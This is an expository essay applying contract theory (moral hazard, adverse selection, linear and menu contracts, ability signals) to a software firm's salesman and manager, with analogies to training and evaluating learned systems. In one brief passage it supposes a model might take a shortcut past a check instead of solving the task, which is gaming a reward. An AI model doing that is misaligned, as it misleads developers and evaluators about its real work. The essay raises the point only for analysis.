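# Paying for Results or for Measured Ability: Incentive Contracts and the Training and Evaluation of Learned Systems

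## Hidden effort, hidden ability and what a principal can measure

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how people with different interests can use agreements about pay, risk and decision rights to work together. Much of it concerns a principal, who wants a job done and sets the rule for rewarding it, and an agent, who does the job. Examples include an employer and a worker, a client and a lawyer, and a company's board and its chief executive. Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their work in the field. Computer scientists have since taken it up, and *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) includes AI agents that work for a fee among the theory's applications. A developer who trains a model with rewards faces a related choice in deciding which measure of the model's behaviour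 the reward will follow.

Suppose a firm that sells accounting software hires a salesman. The owner is the principal and the salesman is the agent. She wants sales, which she can count at the end of each month. She cannot see how hard he works on the road, and she has only a rough idea of how good he is. Sales also depend on things he doesn't control, such as a competitor's price cut. The contract is a rule, agreed before the work starts, that turns what she can measure into pay, such as a monthly salary plus a share of each sale.

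Moral hazard arises when the owner cannot observe the salesman's effort. If she pays him a flat salary, he gains nothing by making an extra call. Adverse selection arises when he knows something about himself, such as his ability, that she does not know when they make the contract. A gifted salesman might then pass himself off as mediocre to get easier terms.

Economists used to distinguish moral hazard from adverse selection by what was hidden, an action or information. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, from a course at MIT, distinguishes them by timing. The problem is moral hazard if both parties know the same things when they sign the contract, and adverse selection if one of them already knows more. Effort that an agent privately put in before meeting the principal therefore creates adverse selection, even though it is a hidden action. Likewise, the salesman's ability is a problem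 of adverse selection only if he knows it, and the principal doesn't, when he signs.

### Outcome, action and ability signals

The owner can address either problem only through things she can measure. These measures are affected by different things, and the same differences appear when the agent is a learned system (a model, such as a language model, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards).

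| Signal | What moves it | For the salesman | For a learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome signal | Effort, ability and luck | Monthly sales | Whether a program it wrote works for the customer |
| Action signal | What the agent did, plus error | A log of his calls and visits | A check on each step of its work |
| Ability signal | What the agent can do, plus error | Schooling, past record, an interview | Its score on a standard test taken before the job |

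In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns against taking the word "effort" literally. It stands for a choice that the agent makes out of the principal's sight and finds burdensome. For a learned system, the closest equivalent may be how many steps it spends on a problem, or whether it solves the problem or finds a shortcut past the check. It is much less clear for a model than for a salesman that taking the longer route is any kind of burden.

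The salesman's past record is an ability signal even though he had to work for those sales. An ability signal only has to be independent of effort in the job that the principal is rewarding, and nothing he does in the new job can change his past record. The same measurement can therefore be either an outcome signal or an ability signal, depending on who uses it and how. A model's score on a coding test is an outcome signal while a developer is rewarding the model for passing that test, but it is an ability signal for a company that looks it up before choosing a model.

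In *Information Asymmetry Between Principal and Agent in Some Performance Evaluation Models*, an accounting dissertation, Li (2020) argues that studies of executive pay should separate measures of ability from measures of performance, such as accounting and market returns, because the two serve different purposes in a contract.

### The linear contract

The owner pays

w = α + βy

where y is the measured outcome, α is a fixed salary and β is the pay-performance sensitivity, the change in pay per unit of measured outcome. A β of 0 is a flat salary. With a β of 1 the salesman keeps everything he adds and carries all the risk.

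The outcome is effort plus noise, y = e + ε, where ε has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Effort costs the salesman ce²/2 in money terms, so each extra unit costs more than the last. He has constant absolute risk aversion R, so he would pay the same premium to avoid a given gamble however rich he was. The owner is risk neutral, so she cares only about her average profit. Georgiadis solves this model in nearly the same symbols in the lecture notes *Module 4*.

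Begin with what the contract is worth to the salesman. His utility is −exp(−R(w − ce²/2)), and with normal noise he ranks contracts by a single sum of money, the certainty equivalent:

α + βe − ce²/2 − Rβ²σ²/2

This is the guaranteed payment he would value as much as the risky job. The last term is his risk premium. It grows with the square of β, because doubling the commission doubles every swing in his pay and so quadruples the variance.

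He chooses e to make this sum as large as possible. A little more effort brings him β and costs him ce, so he stops where the two are equal:

e = β/c

Neither the salary nor the risk affects his choice, because he gets the salary and bears the risk whatever he does.

The owner also has to get him to sign. Suppose he could have a sure sum u elsewhere. She sets the salary so that his certainty equivalent comes to exactly u, because anything above that is a gift:

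α = u − β²/(2c) + Rβ²σ²/2

Her expected profit is the average outcome less average pay, (1 − β)e − α. Putting in the values for e and α gives

β/c − β²/(2c) − Rβ²σ²/2 − u

In this expression β/c is what he produces, β²/(2c) is what the effort costs him and Rβ²σ²/2 is his risk premium. She ends up paying for his effort and for his risk, since he would otherwise work somewhere else. To find the best β, set the derivative to zero: 1/c − β/c − Rβσ² = 0. Multiplying by c and rearranging gives

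β = 1/(1 + cRσ²)

With c = R = σ² = 1, the best β is 0.5, and the salesman supplies effort of 0.5. If u is zero, the average outcome of 0.5 splits into 0.125 to compensate him for his effort, 0.125 to compensate him for his risk and 0.25 in profit for the owner. If she could see his effort, she would ask for e = 1, pay him a flat 0.5 to cover its cost and keep 0.5 herself, so hidden effort halves her profit in this example. She could also get e = 1 by setting β to 1, but she would then have to pay him 0.5 for his effort and 0.5 for his risk, which would leave her no profit.

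The best β falls when the agent is more averse to risk, when effort is costlier or when the outcome is noisier. A better measure can change only the noise. If σ² rises from 1 to 4, β drops to 0.2.

The formula does not include ability. If ability adds a fixed amount a to the outcome, both parties know a, and the salesman's other offers stay the same, the owner lowers the salary by βa and leaves the commission unchanged. Li contrasts this feature of models without adverse selection with a large body of empirical work in which managerial ability is a major determinant of executive pay. The two do not strictly conflict, since an abler manager with better offers elsewhere would earn a higher salary at the same β. But ability can change the slope of the contract only if at least one party does not know it.

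### Why a straight line, and what makes incentives costly

In the model just solved, a contract found by the economist James Mirrlees does better than a linear one. The principal pays a fixed wage unless the outcome falls below some very low cutoff, in which case she punishes the agent severely. With normal noise, an outcome that low is overwhelming evidence of idleness, so the threat can keep the agent working hard even though he is almost never punished if he does. By lowering the cutoff and raising the punishment together, the principal can get as close as she likes to the profit she would make if she could observe his effort.

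Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic because the agent in it has too few choices. A real salesman can see his total grow over the month. If his bonus depends on a target that he has already met, or can no longer reach, he will hold back sales for the next month. A linear contract pays him the same for one more sale on any day. A 1987 result by Holmström and Paul Milgrom justifies the linear formula better than convenience does. They showed that when the agent chooses his effort repeatedly, sees his progress and has the kind of risk aversion assumed above, the best contract is linear in the total.

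In this model, incentives are costly only because the salesman is risk-averse. If R is zero, β is 1, and the owner in effect sells the job to the salesman for a fee and lets him keep the proceeds. That only works if he can pay the fee. Dütting and colleagues study an agent who doesn't mind risk but can never receive a negative payment. Incentives become costly again because the principal can't recover the bonuses by lowering his salary. In their running example, the agent has three actions, which cost him 0, 1 and 2 and bring the principal 0, 4 and 6 on average. The best contract pays him 3 if the top outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, which leaves her 3.5 on average, compared with 3 under the best linear contract.

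A model in training has no money to lose, and nobody has to pay it to take part. The formula β = 1/(1 + cRσ²) could therefore apply to it only if something else took the place of the risk premium.

### When an extra signal is worth having

The owner can usually observe more than sales, such as a log of the salesman's calls, a reference from his last employer or the industry's monthly figures. Holmstrom's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) gave a test, called the informativeness principle, for which of these belong in the contract. An additional signal is valuable if and only if it provides information about the agent's action beyond what the outcome provides. Steven Shavell independently published much the same result that year.

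In symbols, write z for the extra signal. It is worthless when the joint probability of y and z, given effort e, splits into two factors:

f(y, z | e) = g(y | e) · h(z | y)

Effort appears in g but not in h, so once the principal knows y, the probability of any particular z is the same whatever the agent did. Paying on z would add risk without adding incentive. In insurance, for example, care might reduce the chance of a burglary but have no effect on how much the burglars take. Once the insurer knows a burglary has happened, the size of the loss then provides no further information about the householder's care. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss, however large.

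Holmstrom showed that a principal can gain from basing pay partly on a very noisy signal, even though the noise makes pay more erratic. If she puts a small enough weight on the signal, the added risk is negligible compared with the gain in incentives. This holds for a signal that costs nothing to collect, and Holmstrom noted that it may fail when the principal has restricted herself in advance to a narrow class of contracts, such as linear ones.

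A signal can be valuable even if the agent's effort has no influence on it. An outcome depends on both effort and other causes, so the owner can learn about effort either by observing it more directly or by observing the other causes and allowing for them. If the salesman's sales hold steady in a month when every rival's collapse, he has probably worked hard, whereas the same sales in a boom suggest that he hasn't. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) gives the example of a manager whose pay depends on her firm's share price. Her pay should also depend on the share prices of similar firms, which she doesn't control, because they show how much of her own firm's rise was luck.

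Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine runs. The machine can also stop because of a component he can't control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control.

The linear contract lets us calculate the gain. If half of the noise in sales comes from market-wide demand, and the owner can measure that half exactly from her rivals' figures and subtract it, σ² falls from 1 to 0.5. With c and R still at 1, the best β rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and her profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. She pays the salesman a higher commission because the adjusted sales figure is a better measure of his effort.

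A signal of ability can enter a contract indirectly, by helping the owner infer a salesman's effort from his sales. If sales depend on ability and the owner is unsure of his, average sales suggest less effort from a salesman with an excellent record than from a beginner. If she already knows his ability exactly, his record adds no information. If he knows his ability and she does not, the signal also limits what he can gain by hiding it.

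*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* calls the principle the result in this literature that economists believe to be most robust. It adds that researchers have tested whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that the contracts leave out. Such a test can mislead when the job has several parts. As Holmström points out, workers whose pay depends on how they compare with their colleagues have less reason to help them. An oil company that filtered the whole effect of oil prices out of its executives' pay would distort their investment decisions, which should respond to the price.

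### Training signals and evaluation signals

With a learned system, it also matters how people use a measurement. A training signal is a score that a training procedure uses to adjust the model's parameters after it attempts a task, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. An evaluation signal is a measurement that people use to decide something about the model, such as whether to release it or buy it, and taking the measurement doesn't change the parameters. The same mathematics problems can serve either purpose. A commission works because the salesman foresees the pay, whereas a training signal requires no foresight from the model because the adjustment comes afterward. Evaluation can also shape the product without changing any parameters, as when a developer trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best evaluation score. Something similar happens with people. Dütting and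 colleagues observe, of credit scores and university exams, that people who know how an algorithm will classify them put effort into the features it measures.

### Who knows the agent's ability?

Even with the same sales figures and references, a salesman calls for different contracts depending on what he and his employer each know about him. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, classifies hiring problems by this knowledge. If the employer knows the worker's ability and only his effort is hidden, the problem is ordinary moral hazard, and the formula for β applies unchanged. If neither knows his ability at first and he discovers it on the job, the problem is moral hazard with hidden knowledge. If he knows his ability from the start and the employer does not, the problem is adverse selection. He may then acquire credentials to prove his ability, which Rasmusen calls signalling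 if he does so before any offer and screening if he does so in response to one. In another case, the employer and worker are equally uncertain, and both learn from the results.

With a learned system, the developer may also know what the agent can do, since it has usually tested the model more than any buyer has. The model itself may or may not have information about its abilities that no outside test would reveal. For both the salesman and the model, the choice between paying for results and paying for measured ability depends on who knows what the agent can do at the time the principal sets the rule.

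## A manager who knows his own ability

The owner of the software firm now needs someone to run the company. Some candidates would bring in more business than others for the same amount of work. After twenty years of work, a candidate knows roughly how able he is, while the owner has only his record and an interview. Banker, Darrough and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Precontract Information About an Agent's Ability*, work out what she should offer him. Li, a coauthor, reprints the model in his dissertation.

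The model adds ability to the linear contract. The outcome is

y = λa + e + ε

where a is the manager's ability and λ is the amount that each unit of ability adds. Ability is either high, H, or low, L. The manager knows which, and the owner believes that it is high with probability x. Her belief is correct on average, so a share x of the candidates who look like this one really are of type H. As before, he chooses effort e at a cost of ce²/2, has risk aversion R and could get a sure sum u elsewhere. Both types have the same u.

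A contract with salary α and commission β is worth

α + βλa + βe − ce²/2 − Rβ²σ²/2

to a manager of ability a. Both types choose e = β/c, because in this model ability adds to the outcome without making an hour of work more productive.

### Why the able manager would lie

Take c = R = σ² = 1 again, with λ = 0.5, H = 3, L = 2 and u = 0.9. A type H manager then adds 1.5 to the outcome before he does any work, and a type L manager adds 1. With these values, a manager's gain from working, after the cost of his effort, equals his risk premium, so a contract is worth α + βλa to him.

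If the owner knew the manager's type, she would set β at 0.5 for both types and choose a salary that left him with 0.9. That salary is 0.15 for type H and 0.4 for type L. But if she asks the manager his type, type H will claim to be type L. He then collects the salary of 0.4 and expects another 0.75 in commission on what his ability brings in, for a total of 1.15. He gains 0.25 by lying, at the owner's expense.

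She does better to offer a menu of two contracts and let the manager choose. The menu must satisfy three constraints. Each manager will choose the effort that suits him best under the contract he picks, so e = β/c (the effort constraint). His own contract must be worth at least u to him, or he will work elsewhere (participation). He must also value the contract meant for him at least as highly as the other one (truth-telling).

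A standard theorem, the revelation principle, justifies requiring truth-telling even though job candidates plainly exaggerate. If the owner can achieve a result through a hiring process in which candidates bluff, she can also achieve it with a menu of contracts that gives them no reason to bluff. Li accepts that a real negotiation may involve lies that both sides expect, and may still reach the same result.

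### Solving for the two contracts

As in the basic model, the owner leaves type L with exactly u. Type H could pick type L's contract and do the same work. He would then earn commission on his extra ability as well, so the contract is worth β_L λ(H − L) more to him than to type L. To keep him from choosing it, she has to make his own contract worth at least that much more than u. The excess is his information rent, the amount an agent earns above his next-best option because the principal doesn't know his ability:

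rent = β_L λ(H − L)

Type H's rent depends on type L's commission, not his own. The more the owner pays type L for results, the more type H could gain by pretending to be type L.

Her profit from each manager is the average outcome, less the cost of his effort, his risk premium, u and any rent. Weighting the two managers by their probabilities gives

x[λH + β_H/c − β_H²(1 + cRσ²)/(2c) − u − β_L λ(H − L)] + (1 − x)[λL + β_L/c − β_L²(1 + cRσ²)/(2c) − u]

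Type H's commission appears only in his own effort and risk terms, so the best value is the same as in the basic model:

β_H = 1/(1 + cRσ²)

Type L's commission appears twice, in his own profit term and in type H's rent. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − x)(1 − β_L(1 + cRσ²))/c = xλ(H − L)

On the left is the gain from a slightly higher commission if the manager turns out to be type L, multiplied by the chance that he is. On the right is the extra rent if he turns out to be type H, multiplied by the chance of that. With A = cλ(H − L), the solution is

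β_L = (1 − Ax/(1 − x))/(1 + cRσ²)

This commission reaches zero when x = 1/(1 + A) and stays there for any higher x. Type L then does no work and type H gets no rent, so the owner would gain nothing from a negative commission.

A type L manager does not want to pretend to be type H. The contract meant for type H is worth (β_H − β_L)λ(H − L) less to him than his own, because it replaces salary with commission, which he is less able to earn than type H is.

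In the example A is 0.5. If the owner thinks there is a 40% chance that the manager is type H, she offers these two contracts:

| Contract meant for | Salary | Commission | Worth to type H | Worth to type L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type H | 0.317 | 0.5 | 1.067 | 0.817 |
| Type L | 0.567 | 0.333 | 1.067 | 0.900 |

Type H is indifferent between the two contracts, and a slightly higher salary in his own would make him prefer it. He is 0.167 better off than he would be elsewhere. Type L takes the safer contract and gets exactly 0.9.

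### One commission with two jobs

The owner would like to separate the managers without affecting how hard they work, but she can't do it with salary alone because both prefer a higher salary. They differ only in how large an outcome they expect, and so in how much they value a commission. So she has to offer type L less commission and more salary, and the smaller commission makes him work less. As Banker and colleagues put it, the owner has to use pay-performance sensitivity both to induce effort and to sort managers, and the two goals conflict.

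When the owner cuts type L's commission from 0.5 to 0.333, type L's effort falls by the same amount. She loses 0.028 if the manager is type L and saves 0.083 in rent if he is type H. At x = 0.4, the average loss is 0.017 and the average saving is 0.033, so she gains from the cut. A separate measure of ability would let her sort managers while weakening their incentives less.

Her best menu changes with her belief about the manager. The table also gives her profit if she can write only one contract.

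| Chance of type H (x) | Type L's commission | Type H's rent | Profit from the menu | Profit from the best single contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.467 | 0.460 |
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.556 | 0.523 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.680 |

As x rises, the owner is less likely to need type L's contract, so she loses less on average by making it worse. Above x = 0.667 she offers type L a flat salary and he does no work. Type H then loses his whole rent, because he would gain nothing by taking type L's contract instead. He is therefore worst off when the owner is most confident that he is able. Gottlieb and Moreira (2011), in *Simultaneous Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, find a similar result in a more general model, where agents with a low enough chance of success receive a constant payment and no rent.

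The rent also rises and then falls as ability becomes more important. At x = 0.4, it rises from 0.167 when λ is 0.5 to a peak of 0.188 when λ is 0.75, then falls to zero when λ is 1.5. At first, a bigger difference in ability gives type H more to gain by lying. As λ keeps rising, the owner cuts type L's commission so far that type H gains little by lying. Noise in the outcome also reduces the rent because it lowers both commissions. If σ² rises from 1 to 4, the commissions fall to 0.2 and 0.133 and the rent falls to 0.067.

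The owner gains little from writing the second contract in this example. If she offers everyone the same contract and wants both types to accept it, the best commission is (1 − Ax)/(1 + cRσ²). When x is 0.4, this commission is 0.4 and her profit is only 0.007 lower than with the menu. When x is 0.8, the best single contract is one that type L would turn down.

### A correction to the profit formula

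The profits in the table differ from those that Li's published formulas would give. Write q for Ax/(1 − x), so that β_L = (1 − q)/(1 + cRσ²). Type L's effort, after the owner has paid for it and for his risk, then adds

β_L/c − β_L²(1 + cRσ²)/(2c) = (2(1 − q) − (1 − q)²)/(2c(1 + cRσ²)) = (1 − q²)/(2c(1 + cRσ²))

Equations 2.15 and 2.16 of the dissertation have (1 − q)² in the numerator, where the fraction here has 1 − q². With (1 − q)², the fraction equals what the owner pays type L for his effort and risk, not what she has left. The two amounts are equal only when q is 0 or 1. When q is 1, both are zero because type L does no work.

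At x = 0.4 the printed formula gives an expected profit of 0.4. This can't be the profit from the best menu, because the owner could make 0.46 with a single contract. The formula falls short of the best menu's profit by 0.067, which equals the expected rent (0.4 times 0.167), so in effect it subtracts the rent twice.

Li's appendix uses the correct 1 − q² to derive the value of information about ability, so the slip does not affect that result. In a later chapter, another misprint leaves Ax/(1 − x) out of type L's commission in equation 3.12. That would give both types the same commission whenever x is below 1/(1 + A), which contradicts equation 2.11 and the pay formulas that follow it.

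### Better offers for better managers

The assumption that both managers have the same outside offer is doubtful, since other firms would also pay for ability. Li points out that a small difference does not change either contract, because type H already gets more than u. In the example at x = 0.4, type H's outside offer could rise from 0.9 to 1.067 without affecting the contracts.

When type H's outside offer is above 1.067, the owner must pay him more whether or not he could gain by lying, so she can raise type L's commission at no extra cost. If the offer reaches 1.15, she can give both men a salary of 0.4 and a commission of 0.5, which both will accept, and the sorting problem disappears. If the offer is higher still, type L, rather than type H, has a reason to lie. The case for distorting type L's contract is therefore strongest when other employers also cannot see the manager's ability,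 or have little use for it.

Another assumption is that u is below λL, so type L is worth hiring even if he does nothing. Without this assumption, for some values of x the owner would drive type L away and offer type H the ordinary contract from the basic model.

Ability might also make effort more productive. Li argues that his model can cover the case where output is the product of ability and effort, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The algebra is right, but the owner would then be maximizing the logarithm of output less the wage, which isn't her profit. So I would not rely on the formula for β_L in a job where able people get much more out of an extra hour.

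### When one contract is enough

Menus like this one are uncommon in practice. Gottlieb and Moreira (2021), in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, cite Bajari and Tadelis, who concluded from descriptive writing on engineering and construction that firms there don't use menus and mostly use variants of fixed-price and cost-plus contracts. Gottlieb and Moreira show that a single contract can be the principal's best option, even when agents differ in ways she can't see.

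Their agent may have private information about his chances of success, his cost of effort or both, and there can be any number of types. They impose three conditions. Principal and agent are both risk neutral. The agent has limited liability, so no payment to him can be negative. And effort has to change the probabilities of the outcomes in the same proportions for everyone, which they call multiplicative separability:

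p_θ(x_i | e′) − p_θ(x_i | e) = k_θ(e, e′) · h(x_i)

Here x_i is one of the possible outcomes, and p_θ is its probability for an agent of type θ. The amount k can differ between agents, but the pattern h must be the same for all of them. For example, if one manager's extra effort raises the chance of a modest success by two percentage points for every point it adds to the chance of a big success, every other manager's effort must have the same two-to-one effect. The condition always holds if the only outcomes are success and failure.

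For example, suppose success is worth 10 to the owner and failure is worth nothing. She offers a choice between a bonus of 4 for success with no salary, and a safer contract with a salary of 1 and a bonus of 2. A manager succeeds with probability 0.3 if he takes it easy and 0.4 if he works hard, but the effort of working hard lowers his payoff by 0.3. He picks the safer contract and takes it easy, which leaves him with 1.6 on average and her with 1.4.

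Now she withdraws the safer contract. With a bonus of 4, he chooses to work hard and ends up with 1.3, while her profit rises by 1 to 2.4. Of that gain, 0.4 comes from paying him less for the same effort, since at the easy pace the bonus of 4 would bring him 1.2 instead of 1.6. The other 0.6 comes from his extra effort, which raises the chance of success by 0.1, and each success brings her 6. A manager who already preferred the bonus of 4 isn't affected.

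A risk-neutral agent always picks the contract that pays him most for the effort he plans, which is also the one that costs the principal most. Taking choices away from him therefore saves her money as long as he stays and works at least as hard. Each of the three conditions helps ensure that he does.

In Gottlieb and Moreira's model, limited liability keeps the manager from leaving. They assume that he has an action that costs him nothing and that his outside option is worth zero. Since no payment can be negative, he can always accept the job, take that action and lose nothing. Li's type L manager, by contrast, leaves if the owner withdraws his contract, because the remaining contract is worth 0.817 to him and he can get 0.9 elsewhere.

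This difference explains why the two models disagree. Setting R to zero in Li's model makes the manager risk neutral, but at x = 0.4 the owner still offers two contracts, and the best commissions are 1 and 0.667. Risk neutrality doesn't remove the need for a menu when type L can walk away. Gottlieb and Moreira say that their result can fail, even when the only outcomes are success and failure, if the least costly action still costs the agent something and he might therefore refuse the job.

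A contract with a small bonus also insures a risk-averse manager. If the owner withdraws it, the manager bears more risk and values the job less.

Multiplicative separability ensures that all managers agree on which contract gives the stronger incentive. Without it, the best menu can have as many contracts as there are types. The smallest version of Gottlieb and Moreira's counterexample has three outcomes, say no sale, a sale to a hospital and a sale to a school. One manager is good with hospitals and the other with schools. Hard work costs either of them 0.5. It raises the chance of a sale in his own field from 1/4 to 1/2 and lowers the chance of no sale from 1/2 to 1/4, while the chance of a sale in the other field stays at 1/4.

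The owner can offer one contract that pays 2 for a hospital sale and another that pays 2 for a school sale. Each manager picks the contract for his own field, works hard and costs her 1 on average. To motivate both managers with a single contract, she would have to pay 2 for either kind of sale, and each manager would cost her 1.5 on average.

The result also requires hidden effort. In another of their examples, one agent succeeds two times in three at a cost of 1, and another succeeds one time in three at a cost of 2/3. If the principal can observe effort, she offers the abler agent a bonus of 1.5 for success and pays the other a flat 2/3 for working. Neither gains by taking the other's contract, so she sorts them without paying rent. If she can't observe effort, both would take the flat payment and do nothing.

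The single-contract result doesn't require exact separability. With finitely many types and effort levels, Gottlieb and Moreira show that it generally still holds after small changes in the probabilities and costs, though it fails in exceptional cases. They also prove a version without separability for cases where the agent either works or doesn't, types who gain more from effort also find it no costlier, and a better outcome never reduces either party's share. Under separability, if the principal's profit can never fall as output rises and a higher output is always stronger evidence of effort, the best single contract is a debt contract, in which the principal takes output up to a fixed amount and the agent keeps the rest.

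Li's model seems to fit better when an experienced manager has a good job elsewhere, while Gottlieb and Moreira's seems to fit better when a founder needs an investor's money and has no other offer.

### Contracts for many types

With two types and linear contracts, the owner can find her best menu with a few lines of algebra. The problem becomes much harder when there are many types and the contract can set a separate payment for each outcome. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) studies how hard this problem is to solve computationally. The agent in the paper is risk neutral, receives no negative payments and has n possible actions, one of which costs him nothing.

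If there is only one type, a computer can find the cheapest contract that makes the agent choose each action, then keep the most profitable of these contracts. This takes one linear program for each of the n actions, and computers solve linear programs quickly. With T types, a contract may lead each type to a different action, so the same method needs a linear program for every way of assigning actions to types. There are nᵀ such assignments, or about 95 trillion with 5 actions and 20 types.

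Guruganesh and colleagues prove that finding the best menu, or the best single contract, is APX-hard, which means that even approximating it beyond some fixed level of accuracy is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for NP-hard problems. The result holds with as few as five actions. If the number of types is fixed, though, the computing time grows only moderately with the number of actions and outcomes.

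A principal could settle for a linear contract, which gives the agent a share of her reward, since a computer can find the best one quickly. When all types have the same costs, the best linear contract earns her at least a fraction of order 1/(n log T) of the total value the two parties could create together. Guruganesh and colleagues also show that no better guarantee of this kind is possible. The fraction shrinks slowly as types are added and faster as actions are added. This is the worst case, so a principal may do far better on an ordinary problem.

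They could not determine how much more a menu can earn than a single contract. The largest gap they found was a factor of two, but they couldn't rule out a gap that grew with the number of actions and types. Guruganesh, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Menus in Contract Design*, show that the gap does grow. With n actions and T types, the best menu can earn more than the best single contract by a factor of at least the order of n or log T, whichever is larger. A principal who can offer a choice of lotteries over linear contracts can beat the best single linear contract by a factor of order T.

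These agents are risk neutral and have limited liability, as in Gottlieb and Moreira's model. So without separability, a principal who offers only one contract can lose almost all the profit that a menu would have brought her. The loss of 0.007 in the software firm's case comes from a setting with two types and a contract with a single slope, so it is weak evidence about menus in general.

*Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) describes a recent result showing that the computation does not, in general, become easy when agents differ in only one respect, such as their cost per unit of effort. This is because an efficient procedure can convert problems with many hidden characteristics into problems with one, while almost preserving the quality of an approximate solution. The paper also describes an algorithm for the one-characteristic case that comes within any chosen amount of the best profit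 in a reasonable time. The error is a fixed amount of money, not a percentage, so the guarantee is most useful when the principal could make a large profit.

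## What a noisy measure of the manager's ability is worth

The owner's menu depends on her belief about the manager, so she may want to improve that belief before she writes the contracts. She can test the candidate, call his last employer or study the accounts of the division he ran. Li adds such an ability signal, z, to the model. It arrives before the owner makes her offer, and the manager cannot change it.

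### From a reading to a new menu

Write g_H(z) for the probability of a particular reading if the manager is type H, and g_L(z) for its probability if he is type L. Their ratio, ℓ(z) = g_H(z)/g_L(z), is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the owner's odds by this ratio:

new odds of type H = ℓ(z) · x/(1 − x)

Suppose a test gives either a high or a low reading and is right 80% of the time for each type. A high reading is then four times as likely from type H as from type L. If the owner starts with even odds, a high reading raises her belief that the manager is type H to 80%, and a low one reduces it to 20%.

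The same odds appear in type L's commission. With q = Ax/(1 − x) and A = cλ(H − L), as before, his commission after a reading of z is

β_L(z) = (1 − qℓ(z))/(1 + cRσ²)

or zero if qℓ(z) is above 1. Li assumes that a higher reading always has a higher likelihood ratio, so type L's commission falls as the reading rises. As with any rise in x, the owner is then less likely to need type L's contract, so she worsens it to save rent. Type H's commission does not change.

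In the software firm, c = R = σ² = 1, λ = 0.5, H = 3, L = 2, u = 0.9, and the odds are even.

| | Type L's commission | Type H's rent | Owner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.506 |
| After a low reading | 0.438 | 0.219 | 0.403 |
| After a high reading | 0 | 0 | 0.700 |

The two readings are equally likely, so her expected profit with the test is 0.552. The value of a signal is the expected profit with it minus the expected profit without it. Here that value is 0.045, which is the most she should pay for the test.

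After a low reading, her expected profit is lower than it was before the test, but only because she has learned that the candidate is probably type L. If she kept her old menu after the low reading, she would expect 0.375 instead of 0.403. Since she can always ignore a reading, a free signal can't have a negative value.

About nine-tenths of the gain comes from paying type H less. His average rent falls from 0.125 to 0.044, because the test identifies him four times out of five. The rest of the gain comes from type L, whose average effort rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

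When the test is wrong about a type H manager, though, he collects a rent of 0.219, which is more than he would get without a test, so he would like to fail it. Li's assumption that he can't affect the reading seems safe for a university degree or the past profits of a division, but less safe for an examination he sits in the owner's office.

### Risk and the quality of the test

A formula for the value shows what it depends on. Leave aside the output that ability produces by itself and the manager's outside offer, since the test changes neither on average. The owner then earns (1 − 2A(1 − q))/(2c(1 + cRσ²)) from type H and (1 − q²)/(2c(1 + cRσ²)) from type L. Weighting these by x and 1 − x, and using Ax = q(1 − x), gives

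(x + (1 − x)(1 − q)²)/(2c(1 + cRσ²))

After a reading, the same expression holds with her new belief, and with qℓ(z) in place of q. Averaging over the possible readings and subtracting what she earns without the test leaves

V = (1 − x)/(2c(1 + cRσ²)) · {E_L[(1 − qℓ(z))₊²] − (1 − q)₊²}

E_L is the average over the readings that a type L manager would produce, and the plus sign means that a negative value in the bracket counts as zero. This formula is equivalent to Li's longer ones, which treat low and high initial beliefs separately.

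Outcome noise σ² and risk aversion R appear only in the denominator, so the test's value falls when either rises. If σ² goes from 1 to 4, the value drops from 0.045 to 0.018. Noisier sales reduce both commissions and type H's rent, so the owner gains less from telling the two types apart.

Li attributes this effect to the commission's use in both motivating and sorting managers. He argues that if the owner paid everyone the same commission, knowing the manager's type would save her λ(H − L) whenever he was type H, regardless of how much risk he faced. But the rent would then be βλ(H − L), and the best β falls as risk rises. Risk would therefore lower the value of the signal even if the owner did no sorting.

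The value of the test, by contrast, rises with its sensitivity and its precision. Li proves this for readings that are normally distributed with mean θa and variance σ_z². The sensitivity θ is how far the average reading moves when ability rises by one unit, and the precision is 1/σ_z². A noisy test barely changes the owner's belief, so she barely changes the menu.

The value of a two-reading test can rise steeply with its accuracy. At λ = 0.5, a test that is right 60% of the time is worth only 0.005, one that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.069, and a perfect one is worth 0.094.

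### Why the value rises and then falls

In this model, a measure of ability becomes more valuable as ability matters more to output, but only up to a point. The table below shows calculations from the model, with the same settings as before except for λ. The profit columns again leave out the manager's outside offer and the output from ability itself.

| λ | Profit without a test | Profit with the 80% test | Value of the 80% test | Value of a 90% test | Value of a perfect test |
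|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.202 | 0.045 | 0.069 | 0.094 |
| 0.84 | 0.128 | 0.187 | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.125 |

While λ is small, the uninformed owner's profit falls quickly as λ rises. Each unit of commission in type L's contract costs her more in rent to type H, so she cuts the commission further. An owner with the test can restore most of the commission when the reading is low, so her profit falls more slowly and the gap between the two owners' profits widens.

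At λ = 1 the uninformed owner has cut type L's commission to zero. Her profit then stays at 0.125 as λ rises further, all of it from type H's effort. The informed owner's profit can still fall, because she still pays type L a commission after a low reading. She then believes there is a 20% chance that the manager is type H, and the rent she would owe type H grows with λ. She therefore cuts type L's commission after a low reading from 0.438 at λ = 0.5 to 0.25 at λ = 2 and zero at λ = 4. The test is worthless at λ = 4 because both readings lead her to the same menu.

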